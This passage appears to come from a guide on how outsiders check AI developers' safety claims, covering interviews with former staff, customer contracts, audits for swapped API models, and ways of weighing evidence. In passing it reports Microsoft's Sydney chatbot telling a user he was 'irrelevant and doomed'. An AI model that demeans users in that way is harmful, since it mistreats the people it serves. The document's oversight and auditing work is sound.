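An investor should leave most of the questions on the right to a journalist or a research institute.

After asking about dates, the interviewer can ask whether a written record exists, roughly when someone wrote it and who received it, without requesting copies. These details matter because a bare statement that "there was a memo" is hard to follow up. If the source can lawfully say that the head of testing sent a two-page memo to the launch committee in the first week of May, an auditor or a regulator can demand that memo by description, and the company would have to produce it or explain why it can't.

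Her notes should separate what the source saw, what he heard and from whom, and what he concluded. This matters most when several people agree. All six of Kahn's sources could know that the team's requests failed, but if they knew the reason only from McGrew, there is only one source for the reason. Agreement is stronger evidence when she talks to each person separately and doesn't mention what the others said.

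Former employees who post about their resignation are easy to find but unlikely to be typical. A better list starts from the names on the developer's research papers and system cards, and includes people who left for a university, to have children or because they were bored. There are many former staff to approach. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that, by a former employee's count, nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left, and Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, describes safety researchers leaving OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week in February. The checker should publish, with the result, how many people she approached, how many refused and how many answered.

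Someone who left on good terms is especially useful for confirming routine details. If a contented former engineer and an angry one both say that a test planned for three weeks took one week, their feelings about the company hardly matter. The interviewer can also ask each of them what the company did well. A critic who can name something, as Campbell did in court, is easier to believe about the rest, though one who can't may still be truthful.

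### Motives, blind spots and silence

If a source has a grievance against the company, a checker should discount their judgments more than their checkable claims, such as dates. Someone the company fired may describe a careless culture where others saw an ordinary deadline, but they gain little by inventing a meeting that several colleagues could deny.

Shares usually have the opposite effect. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, so a 1% change in the company's value makes him about $300 million richer or poorer. Few people own nearly that much, but the effect may feel just as strong to a former engineer whose savings are mostly in his old employer's shares. His praise is therefore weak evidence, and his criticism deserves more weight because it goes against his financial interest. The interviewer has to know which shares he holds, if any, and whether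 he has already sold any.

A new job at a rival can change what people say or notice about their former employer, so it often helps to check whether they made a statement before taking the job. Leike joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI, but he had already posted his complaint about compute, so a checker can rely on that post more than on anything he has said about OpenAI since.

Even honest people with no stake see only part of a company's work. A member of a safety team may believe that nobody ran a certain test when another team did. Interviewers should tell him the company's version and ask whether it could be true. What former staff know also goes out of date quickly. Campbell's evidence about 2023 and 2024 is useful for judging how well OpenAI kept its word then, but she never worked with the models it sells now.

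Silence is the easiest thing to misread. Most of the prominent accounts come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would be a mistake to conclude that Google DeepMind or Meta has nothing to complain about. Suppose six people saw a manager skip a test, and each has a 5% chance of ever telling an outsider. If they decide independently, the chance that all six stay silent is

0.95⁶ ≈ 74%.

If nobody skipped the test, silence is certain, so hearing nothing barely helps to tell whether anyone did. If each witness instead had a 30% chance of speaking, the chance of all six staying silent would be only 12%, and silence would be fairly good evidence that nothing had happened. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the firings at OpenAI expose the risks of self-policing, though Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so hears mainly from people in trouble. If the firings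 also frighten witnesses, as the three researchers say, an outsider can now infer less from a quiet month at OpenAI than a year ago.

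## Checking deployment practices with customers

Customers have less to lose by talking than former staff do, and most of what they know about a developer is in their own contracts, settings and logs. A large customer may have agreed to keep its special terms confidential, but developers publish their standard terms, and a checker can become a customer for a few dollars. Customers can't help check models that a developer never releases.

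### What customers can see

| What the customer sees | A claim it could test | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and data-retention settings | "We look for misuse across many conversations" | The contract forbids the developer to keep conversations |
| Notices of model changes | "We tell customers before we change a model" | The answers change sharply and no notice arrives |
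| Outages | "We took the model offline when we found the fault" | The customer's logs show the model answering during that time |
| Refusals | "The model refuses requests of this kind" | It answers many of them |
| Account suspensions | "We act quickly against misuse" | The customer reported a stolen account, and it stayed open for weeks |
| Incident reports | "We inform everyone affected" | An affected customer learned of the incident from the news |

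Most of these observations are better for refuting a claim than for confirming it. If a developer warns a bank that someone is using a stolen password, the bank knows the developer caught one thief but not how many it missed.

Suspensions are especially hard to interpret. Anthropic's terms for schools let it end a customer's access "at its sole discretion" if it believes there is misuse, but a contract can't show how often the company does so. Public complaints come mainly from customers who think they lost access unfairly, because those who deserved to lose it mostly keep quiet. A checker who collects complaints will therefore hear mainly about mistakes.

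She should also choose whom to ask at the customer's company. The head of security receives the incident notices and the engineers keep the logs, but the manager who chose the supplier has a reason to defend that choice.

### Anthropic's data-retention terms

Customers can't see whether a developer reviews their conversations, but a contract can show whether the developer has kept anything to review.

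Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and required business customers to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Some of these customers had "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic didn't store this material. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so "it is not sufficient to run automated analysis on each interaction separately" and then discard the data. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* adds that Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years.

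Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms. The Free Press Journal notes that Microsoft was selling the same model to customers at the time. The restriction is decent evidence that Anthropic's retention policy was real, because a company would be unlikely to limit its staff's use of a helpful tool over a rule it expected Anthropic to ignore.

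Less than three months later, Anthropic relented and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic's software searches the data for misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers may use Fable with no data retention. The headline of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, suggests that the exemption also covers Mythos, the more restricted model, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers it only for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

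If Anthropic now claimed to monitor all use of Fable for misuse that spans many conversations, the claim would be false for the exempt customers, by the company's own account of what such monitoring requires. Its real-time filters still apply to them, so the gap covers only misuse that no single exchange reveals. Exempt customers are probably respectable banks and hospitals, which makes the gap less serious. But Anthropic also reports that some misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and anyone using an exempt customer's stolen credentials would be exempt too.

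A customer can quickly check its own data retention status. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* describes a setting that organisations with zero retention must switch on before they can use these models, unless Anthropic has exempted them. A checker could ask a dozen companies whether they have an exemption, when it began and whether the new system has replaced it. Only Anthropic and its cloud partners could work out what share of Fable's use is exempt. Once the new system is running, customers will be the best people to ask how many warnings arrive and what happens to them, because Anthropic's staff won't need to review the warnings.

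The episode also shows customers pushing a developer towards weaker monitoring. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Fable's retention problems, which the prospectus discusses on page 49, among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. A developer in that position can quickly lose revenue by keeping a safeguard that its customers dislike.

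The endorsements a developer publishes are much less informative than complaints. In *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, Stripe's head of security praises Anthropic for "setting a strong standard" on transparency about retention. In the later announcement, Stripe praises the replacement policy, which lets Stripe keep the logs itself. Both opinions may be sincere, but Anthropic would have published favourable comments about either policy.

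### Testing for a swapped model

A customer who pays for one model can't see which model answers. A provider could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model or by compressing the original, storing its parameters with less precision. This matters for safety because the test results in a system card are for a particular model and may not hold for its substitute.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried the obvious ways of finding out.

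| Test | What Cai and colleagues found | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | It names its family at best, and seldom its size or compression | A hidden instruction to give another name |
| Train software to recognise its style | About 50% accuracy at telling compressed from original models, no better than guessing | Compression |
| Give it a standard exam | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and a compressed copy 77.8% | Compression, or sending known exam questions to the real model |
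| Compare many answers statistically with those of a genuine copy | No better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from a compressed copy | Swapping only some requests |
| Compare the probabilities the model gave its words | The most sensitive test, though hardware differences add noise | Hiding the probabilities, as Anthropic did in March 2025 |

They thought confidential computing was the most robust remedy, because the protected chip can also certify which model it is running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced output by less than 3%, but the provider has to agree to install it.

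Later tests need only the text of the answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each answer among answers that the auditor generates with her own copy of the model. If the provider uses the same model, every rank should be equally likely. But honest providers also differ in how random they make the answers, whether they penalise repetition and what standing instructions they add, and they usually don't disclose these choices.

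Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, found a way to allow for this. The auditor again needs her own copy of the claimed model, which gives a probability for each word (strictly, each token) in an answer. The less probable the word, the greater its "surprise", defined as minus the logarithm of that probability. She adds up the surprise over the whole answer and calculates

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.

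Unusual but honest settings shift the scores of all the answers together, so she adjusts the assumed randomness until the scores average about zero. After this adjustment, a substitute model still produces a few answers with very high scores. She counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the count with what the real model produces under 16 to 19 honest settings. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, the limit was 5 in 200. If a provider diverts a tenth of the requests, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, and the test raises an alarm if six or more have z above 3.

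The table shows how often the test caught a provider that diverted 10% of requests, using 200 requests per audit.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, from Qwen's developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | A related Gemma model | 89% | 100% |

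An audit cost less than 16 cents in requests and took a few minutes of computing. On 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. After Mei and colleagues calibrated older tests, including the rank-based test, for the same honest differences, those tests detected none of the main 10% swaps with short answers.

The new test still passed heavily compressed versions almost every time when the answers were short. It also flagged a provider that openly adds its own instructions in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, so a flag is a reason to ask the provider about its settings before accusing it. The main limitation is that the auditor needs the model's parameters, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish for the models that matter most here.

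Two other methods from 2026 don't need them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates what share of requests a reseller diverts and which model receives them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) compare a service's current responses with its earlier ones. They send very short random prompts three times each, with the model's randomness set as low as possible, and keep the prompts that produce more than one first word. For these prompts, the model finds two words about equally likely, so even a tiny change to its parameters can make it permanently favour one of them.

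Suppose the auditor has five such prompts, each with two equally likely answers, and sends each one three times a day. If nothing has changed, a prompt gets the same answer all three times on a quarter of days. All five do so on the same day only (1/4)⁵ of the time, or about one day in a thousand. If she sees this happen, she has good reason to suspect a change.

Chauvin and colleagues watched 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public notices confirmed one of these changes, saying that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Checking every hour would cost about 52 cents per service per year, though most of the models tested were cheap. The method failed on two services that hide the model's reasoning, because the auditor never sees the first word the model generates. This seriously limits the method's use on frontier models,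 whose developers often hide that reasoning.

Even a confirmed change may be an accident. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Customers with dated logs could help check a developer's account of when such a fault began and ended.

### Comparing safeguards with the system card

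Some model swaps are safeguards. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days* reports that Fable 5 passes certain queries about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. A test for swapped models might flag this even though Anthropic disclosed it. A researcher who asks Fable 5 about biology may also be measuring Opus 4.8 without realising it, so she has to compare what a customer receives with the system card's results for the whole service, including its filters.

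Suppose a developer claims in its system card that its service refuses 98% of harmful requests. A tester with the developer's permission sends 200 similar requests, and the service answers 12. At the stated rate, she would expect it to answer four, and the chance of 12 or more is below one in a thousand, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But her requests may have been harder to recognise as harmful than the developer's, or the developer may have changed its filters since writing the card. She can narrow down the explanation by asking for a sample of the original requests and repeating the test on another date.

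Published comparisons of this kind are rare. The closest is *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which studied unofficial resellers that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. The researchers found 17 such services mentioned in the code of 187 academic papers and tested three in detail. Of 24 models on offer, 11 failed an identity check. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when they bought it from Google and about 37% through the resellers.

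Some of the resellers' versions gave less harmful answers than the official model, while others had nearly twice its harmfulness score. A customer of these services could blame Google for a reseller's failure, or credit Google with a safeguard that its own model lacks. Zhang and colleagues caution that an identity check can't prove which model answered, and that their results don't cover the other 14 services. The study also didn't include official partners such as Microsoft's cloud. Still, a checker should ask every customer where it bought access before recording anything about the model.

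### Microsoft's test in India

In November 2022 a user in India, Deepa Gupta, complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". The post attracted attention three months later, after Microsoft had launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a similar chatbot (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Microsoft explained that Sydney was an old code name for a feature "based on earlier models", which it had been testing in India since late 2020.

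Daniel Kokotajlo described the GPT-4 test in India to the New York Times in June 2024, nearly two years before Rosie Campbell testified about it. Repeating what others had told him, he said Microsoft had run the test without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the tests in India had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model.

After the article appeared, Microsoft reversed its denial. In the updated version, Roose (2024) quotes Shaw as saying that "after more research" the company had found that Bing ran a small trial that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. Shaw also confirmed that the safety board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later. So Microsoft had admitted the main point long before Campbell went to court.

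Microsoft was the obvious company to ask, but its first answer was wrong. Shaw may have repeated in good faith what colleagues told him, as a Walgreens executive might have done about Theranos. A checker should have asked which records he had looked at, since Bing's engineers presumably knew which models they had connected. OpenAI's directors might not have helped much either. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, says Altman didn't tell them about the test.

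The NZ Herald's copy of the article contains Shaw's initial denial but not the later correction, so someone who found that copy would conclude that Microsoft disputed the whole story. The Indian newspaper Madhyamam wrongly dates Microsoft's confirmation to after a New Yorker investigation in 2026.

Gupta's complaint was a useful early sign that Microsoft was testing a badly behaved chatbot. He couldn't have known whether a safety board had approved it. He also may not have been talking to GPT-4, since Sydney predated the trial and Mollman couldn't authenticate the conversation. A checker who read the forum in 2022 would have known to ask Microsoft what it was testing in India, but would still have needed an insider or a record to find the breach.

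### Customers who can't or won't tell

The trial in India was small, so most people who used Bing that month would not have noticed it. Developers often try changes on a few customers first, and large customers may negotiate their own settings. A checker who wants to know what ordinary users receive should therefore collect evidence from several kinds of account, not just from one big company with a special contract.

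Governments are often the customers whose use matters most, and military and intelligence agencies keep their use secret. Even the developer may not know what they do with its model. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike on a school in Iran. If a developer claims that no government uses its model for a certain purpose, a checker should ask how the developer would know if one did. Evidence from companies that use the model for accounting does not help test that claim.

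Surveys reach many more customers than a checker can phone, but some are run by investors with a stake in the result. Menlo Ventures, which surveys businesses about the AI models they buy, has invested in Anthropic. Its figures may still be accurate, but a reader should check how it chose respondents and whether a survey by a firm without such a stake found similar results.

Surveys of buyers also tend to ask about price, quality and plans to spend more. A law firm that has used Fable for months to read contracts can report that the model is accurate and rarely offline. The firm has never asked it for help with a biological weapon, so the firm's satisfaction is no evidence of how the model would respond to such a request.

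## Weighing the sources together and stating a verdict

Most evidence in a channel check is stronger than a law firm's satisfaction with Fable, but some is only slightly stronger. A checker therefore needs a way to combine the evidence that doesn't just count how many people agree.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For evidence against a claim, it is easier to turn the ratio round. Suppose a checker thinks she had a 30% chance of hearing a certain complaint if the developer's claim is false, and a 10% chance if it is true. The complaint then has a ratio of 3 against the claim. The law firm's satisfaction has a ratio of 1, because it is equally likely whether or not Fable's safeguards work. To combine evidence, she multiplies:

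odds against the claim afterwards = odds against it beforehand × ratio.

In an invented case, a developer says it gave 20% of its compute to safety research last year. The checker starts at even odds, or 1 to 1. She receives three reports that the real share was far lower. The strongest, with a ratio of 3, comes from a former employee who helped prepare the compute budget. The other two, a newsletter that cites unnamed staff and a note by a financial analyst, each have a ratio of 2.

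| Where the reports came from | Calculation | Odds against the claim | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate origins | 3 × 2 × 2 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| The newsletter and the analyst used the same source | 3 × 2 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Both only repeated the budget employee | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The chance that the developer told the truth rises from 8% in the first row to 25% in the last, although nobody has retracted a statement.

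Usually the checker can't be sure who copied whom. Suppose there is an even chance that the analyst simply repeated the newsletter, which had its own source. Working alone, he would have written his note with a probability of 40% if the claim is false and 20% if it is true. If he was copying, he would have written it either way. The ratio for his note is then

(0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40%) ÷ (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20%) = 70% ÷ 60% ≈ 1.17,

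and the three reports together give 7 to 1, hardly better than if he had certainly copied.

The verdict also depends on the starting odds. If good earlier evidence had put her at 4 to 1 in favour of the claim, three independent reports would still leave her at 3 to 1 against it, while three versions of one report would leave her at 4 to 3 in favour.

All these ratios are guesses, because nobody has a record of past safety claims to calculate them from. She should decide what ratio to give each possible answer before she makes the call, since she may be tempted to be generous to an answer she hoped for. She should also try lower ratios. With ratios of 2, 1.5 and 1.5, three independent reports give odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

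### Where the published estimates come from

Research groups, market analysts and newspapers often publish similar figures for AI compute, partly because they use one another's. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimates of who owns the world's AI chips rely "significantly" on analysts' public research and are no substitute for their private research.

To divide Nvidia's sales among the big cloud companies, Epoch AI averages estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. Bloomberg gave shares of Nvidia's revenue, including 19% for Microsoft, while Omdia counted chips. To compare them, Epoch AI scaled Omdia's numbers to add up to 45% of Nvidia's revenue, a total chosen to fit Bloomberg's. This put Microsoft at 18%. That is close to Bloomberg's 19% partly because of the scaling, so the better comparison is between the companies' ratios, which the scaling doesn't change. Microsoft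 bought 2.0 times as much as Meta on Bloomberg's figures and 2.2 times as much on Omdia's.

Epoch AI then adjusted the shares to fit Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, so the match between the shares and those statements can't count as a test. It also uses SemiAnalysis's figures for rental prices, bulk discounts and the division of Meta's chips, so agreement between the two about Meta would be weak evidence that either is right.

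The estimate of Anthropic's capacity is a more extreme case. The figure of 1.4 GW comes from an OpenAI memo that Bloomberg and CNBC reported in April 2026. Quartz (2026) relayed their reports, and Epoch AI built its estimate on the same number. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* then stated that Anthropic had "reported" 1.4 GW, presenting a rival's estimate as a self-report. A careless reader could count these as five independent sources, although they all rely on the memo.

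Independent sources do sometimes confirm each other. CoreWeave disclosed in its prospectus how many chips it ran and how much power they needed. From the increases during 2024, Epoch AI calculated that each H100 or H200 needed 1,472 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. A separate calculation from the power rating of Nvidia's servers gave 1,454 watts. The two results differ by about 1%, and CoreWeave's meters and Nvidia's specifications don't depend on each other.

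Estimates with a shared origin can still support some comparisons. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 8 and 12 million chips, of which company A bought 20% and company B bought 15%. A would have 1.6 to 2.4 million chips and B would have 1.2 to 1.8 million. The ranges overlap, but A has more chips than B whatever the total is. Epoch AI similarly warns its readers about overlapping intervals.

### The mystery of Broadcom's $10 billion customer

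On 4 September 2025 Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told investors that a new customer, which he didn't name, had placed over $10 billion of orders for "AI racks based on our XPUs". XPU is Broadcom's name for the custom AI chips it helps other companies develop.

The Financial Times reported the same day that OpenAI would produce its first chip with Broadcom in 2026. Reuters repeated the claim in *OpenAI set to start mass production of its own AI chips* (2025), but said it couldn't immediately verify the report. The article mentioned Tan's unnamed customer separately.

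Others connected the two facts. The Decoder's *OpenAI to mass-produce custom AI chips with Broadcom* reported that several sources "confirmed that the customer is OpenAI". The investment site Barchart reported that multiple analysts had identified OpenAI as the customer and cited the reports about its chip. Broadcom's shares rose 9.4% the next day. TechRadar's *Nvidia's biggest customers are lining up to take it down using ASICs*, which drew on the trade publication The Next Platform, based the identification on "industry reports and timing".

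On 13 October OpenAI (2025) announced that Broadcom would help it build and deploy enough chips of its own design to use 10 GW of power. But Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, told CNBC that he would love a $10 billion purchase order from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "He has not given me that PO yet," he said, as CRN's *Broadcom Vs. Nvidia, AMD* recounts. His remark cast doubt on what had looked like final proof that OpenAI was the September customer. Also on 13 October, Bass and Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI-Broadcom agreement sends shares of chipmaker soaring*, still cited people familiar with the matter who had identified that customer as OpenAI.

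A few days later, an analyst at the bank Mizuho suggested that the customer was Anthropic, according to Barchart. CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* reports that Tan confirmed this on 11 December and disclosed a second order from Anthropic, worth $11 billion. One source is enough here because Tan's company took the order.

The mistake was reasonable, because OpenAI had been developing a chip with Broadcom for 18 months. But news of that project would probably have come out whether or not OpenAI had placed the September order, so it was weak evidence about the buyer. People also seem to have assumed that a new customer for custom chips must have designed its own, but Anthropic had ordered TPUs, which Google designs and Broadcom helps produce.

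A compute estimate based on the rumour would have been badly wrong. Tan later spoke of supplying Anthropic with 1 GW of TPUs in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If the two orders cover that gigawatt, crediting the first to OpenAI would have added to OpenAI's total about 650,000 H100-equivalents that belonged to Anthropic.

A checker could have asked each source whether he had seen the order, and if not, who had told him the buyer's name. The Next Platform's *Broadcom Goes Wide With AI Systems And Takes On The ODMs* points out that Kawwas's reply didn't strictly answer the question he was asked. OpenAI might have placed a smaller order, or bought through a partner. The checker could have asked him whether any part of the $10 billion came from OpenAI, directly or through another company, which would have been harder to answer with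 a joke.

### How a developer could defeat the checks

Nothing suggests that anyone planned the confusion over Broadcom's customer. But a developer that wanted to mislead outsiders could do so in several ways, most of which look like normal business.

A developer could put gag clauses in its suppliers' contracts. Secrecy about customers is common in the chip industry, and TrendForce's *Anthropic Emerges as Broadcom’s Mega-Client; Margin Challenges Ahead* (2025) notes that Broadcom usually keeps its major clients secret, so a checker can infer almost nothing from a supplier's refusal to talk. She can use evidence the contract doesn't control, such as planning files, satellite images and the disclosures that securities law requires. This evidence takes longer to collect and mostly covers buildings and chips. If the clause covers a data-labelling contractor's instructions, she may have to wait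 for a regulator with the power to demand them.

Selective leaks are harder to resist because the checker is glad to have them. Suppose a developer tells a journalist that its safety teams' compute doubled last year, but leaves out that the company's total compute tripled. The leak is accurate, but safety's share of compute has fallen by a third, for example from 20% to about 13%. The remedy is to ask for the total and treat the leak as a self-report until the total is available. That may take months, as it did with Anthropic's 2025 spending, which became public only in autumn 2026. Ignoring all leaks would still be a mistake, since the early reports of that spending turned out to be fairly accurate.

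If a checker asks the developer for customers to interview, the developer will probably suggest satisfied ones and may tell them what to expect. She should instead find her own through public contracts, conference programmes and job advertisements that mention the model, and ask them for dated logs rather than opinions. Far fewer of these customers will agree to talk. If one in ten does, she will have to approach 200 to get 20 interviews. She should also call the person who supposedly signed any written endorsement, because the ones Theranos showed Walgreens were forged.

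Spending through intermediaries could hide computing power altogether. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell them on, and it describes its figures for these indirect customers as estimates. Epoch AI notes that joint ventures and special-purpose companies own part of some developers' data centres, usually to raise money. Roughly a quarter of the computing power in Nvidia's chips belongs to owners for whom Epoch AI has no full breakdown. That quarter is more than 3 million H100-equivalents, so a hidden 300,000 would be less than a tenth of it.

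The best countermeasure is to compare the number of chips a company ordered with the number in its buildings. Such a comparison is the basis for an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. The comparison takes a lot of work, because someone has to trace the owners, lenders and tenants of each site. Small errors in a large total can also look like missing chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. The range is wide because hidden chips are hard to count.

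A developer that knows which checks to expect can prepare for them. A checker should publish her methods after each round but keep the next round's sites, customers and dates secret. However, this makes successive rounds harder to compare.

### Five verdicts

A short scale works better than a probability for stating the verdict. A figure like "86%" suggests more precision than the checker's guesses support, and a reader can't tell from it what kind of evidence she had. The ratios in the table combine all the evidence after she has merged reports with a shared origin. They leave out her starting odds so that what she already thought of the company doesn't affect the verdict. The exact limits are a matter of convention, but she should fix them before she begins.

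| Verdict | Evidence it needs | Example from the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | A ratio of at least 20 against the claim, from an authentic record or two separate first-hand witnesses, and no reply that explains it | The budget employee's account and a dated allocation table that both give 6% |
| In doubt | A ratio of at least 2 against the claim, but not enough to contradict it | The three reports, whether or not they share an origin |
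| Consistent | No serious conflict, from checks that could have found one, but too little support to corroborate the claim | Cloud bills that match the developer's total compute, and safety staff who remember getting most of the chips they asked for |
| Corroborated | A ratio of at least 20 in favour, from at least two separate origins outside the developer's control | Two former budget staff, found separately, who each remember a share of about a fifth and can say how they knew it |
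| Untestable | No available source would see a difference between true and false, or the developer rejects every precise version of the claim | The developer won't say what counts as safety research |

Even with three independent reports, the verdict on the invented claim is only "in doubt", because a checker who always announced a contradiction at odds of 12 to 1 would wrongly accuse about one developer in thirteen.

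"Consistent" is a much weaker verdict than "corroborated". The cloud bills in the table don't show how the developer divided its compute. The staff's memories are slightly better evidence, since a team short of compute would probably remember it, but a small team can get everything it asks for and still use very little. OpenAI's figure for its own power capacity should also be rated "consistent", because the spending estimate that agrees with it is also based on the company's numbers.

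The weaker verdict is more useful if the checker also states how far from the truth a claim would have to be before she would probably have noticed. For example, she could write "Consistent: we would probably have noticed a share below 5%, but not one of 12%." A developer would find it hard to use that wording as an advertisement.

### Before and after publication

The developer should see the precise claim, the evidence against it and the proposed verdict before anyone else does, and have perhaps ten working days to reply. It should be allowed to correct facts but not edit the verdict. A good reply contains something new that the checker can test, such as a list of safety projects she had missed. A general assurance such as "We take safety extremely seriously" should be published with the result but should not change the verdict. The checker should also ask who prepared the reply and from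 which records, because a spokesman can be wrong in good faith, as Microsoft's was about the trial in India.

The reply period is also when a source is most at risk, because the developer will try to work out who talked. If four people attended the meeting where managers cut the safety budget, the checker can give the quarter instead of the date and leave out a phrase that only one of them would use. She can ask the source to check the draft for identifying details, but not to approve its conclusions. Removing details makes the claims harder for the developer to answer and means readers have to take more on trust. An outside lawyer or academic who reads the full notes in confidence can confirm that the witnesses exist and are separate people. If no version is safe for the source, she should leave the evidence out and accept a weaker verdict.

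Errors can stay online long after they have been corrected elsewhere. The Next Platform admitted in October that it had been wrong about Broadcom's customer "like everyone else". Fortune's copy of the story by Bass and Ghaffary still named OpenAI as the customer in late March 2026, more than three months after Tan had named Anthropic. A checker should put a dated correction at the top of the original page and write to the people who cited it. She also has to recalculate every verdict that used the faulty source, which is easier if she has published her calculations, as Epoch AI does with its data and code.

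A false accusation can drive customers from a careful developer to a careless one and expose the checker to a libel suit. It also gives every developer a reason to publish less and makes the next accusation easier to dismiss. False reassurance can lead a regulator to move on to another company, an insurer to lower its price, and an employee who knows the truth to decide that nobody would believe him. A developer that wrongly receives a verdict of "corroborated" has no reason to complain, so a checker will hear far more about her false accusations and may become too lenient. Reviewing a few old favourable verdicts each year would help correct for that.

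### When to demand inside access

Asking to see the developer's records does much less harm than an accusation if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, so it needs less evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that missing a false claim would do ten times as much harm as an unnecessary inspection. If p is the chance that the claim is false, an inspection is worth demanding when

10 × p > 1 × (1 − p),

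which means whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. The invented claim passes that test easily even if all three reports came from one person. For a trivial claim, missing a falsehood might do less harm than the inspection itself, and then even 40% wouldn't justify one.

A demand makes most sense when a claim that matters for safety is in doubt and the developer's records could settle it. It also makes sense when such a claim can't be tested from outside, as with most claims about unreleased models, or when suppliers' figures add up to much more compute than the developer has accounted for. Even a verdict of "consistent" can justify a demand if the smallest falsehood the check would have caught is still dangerous.

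The demand should be narrow enough that refusing it looks unreasonable. In the invented case, the checker could ask the company to show an auditor its compute allocations for two quarters of the auditor's choosing, the job logs behind them and its definition of safety research. The auditor would publish only the resulting percentage. A research institute can't force a developer to agree, so it should send the same request to the regulator, the developer's insurer and large customers whose contracts are soon up for renewal. If the developer still refuses, the checker should publish the refusal and the stated reason beside the verdict, but leave the verdict unchanged unless she has grounds to think an honest company would have agreed.
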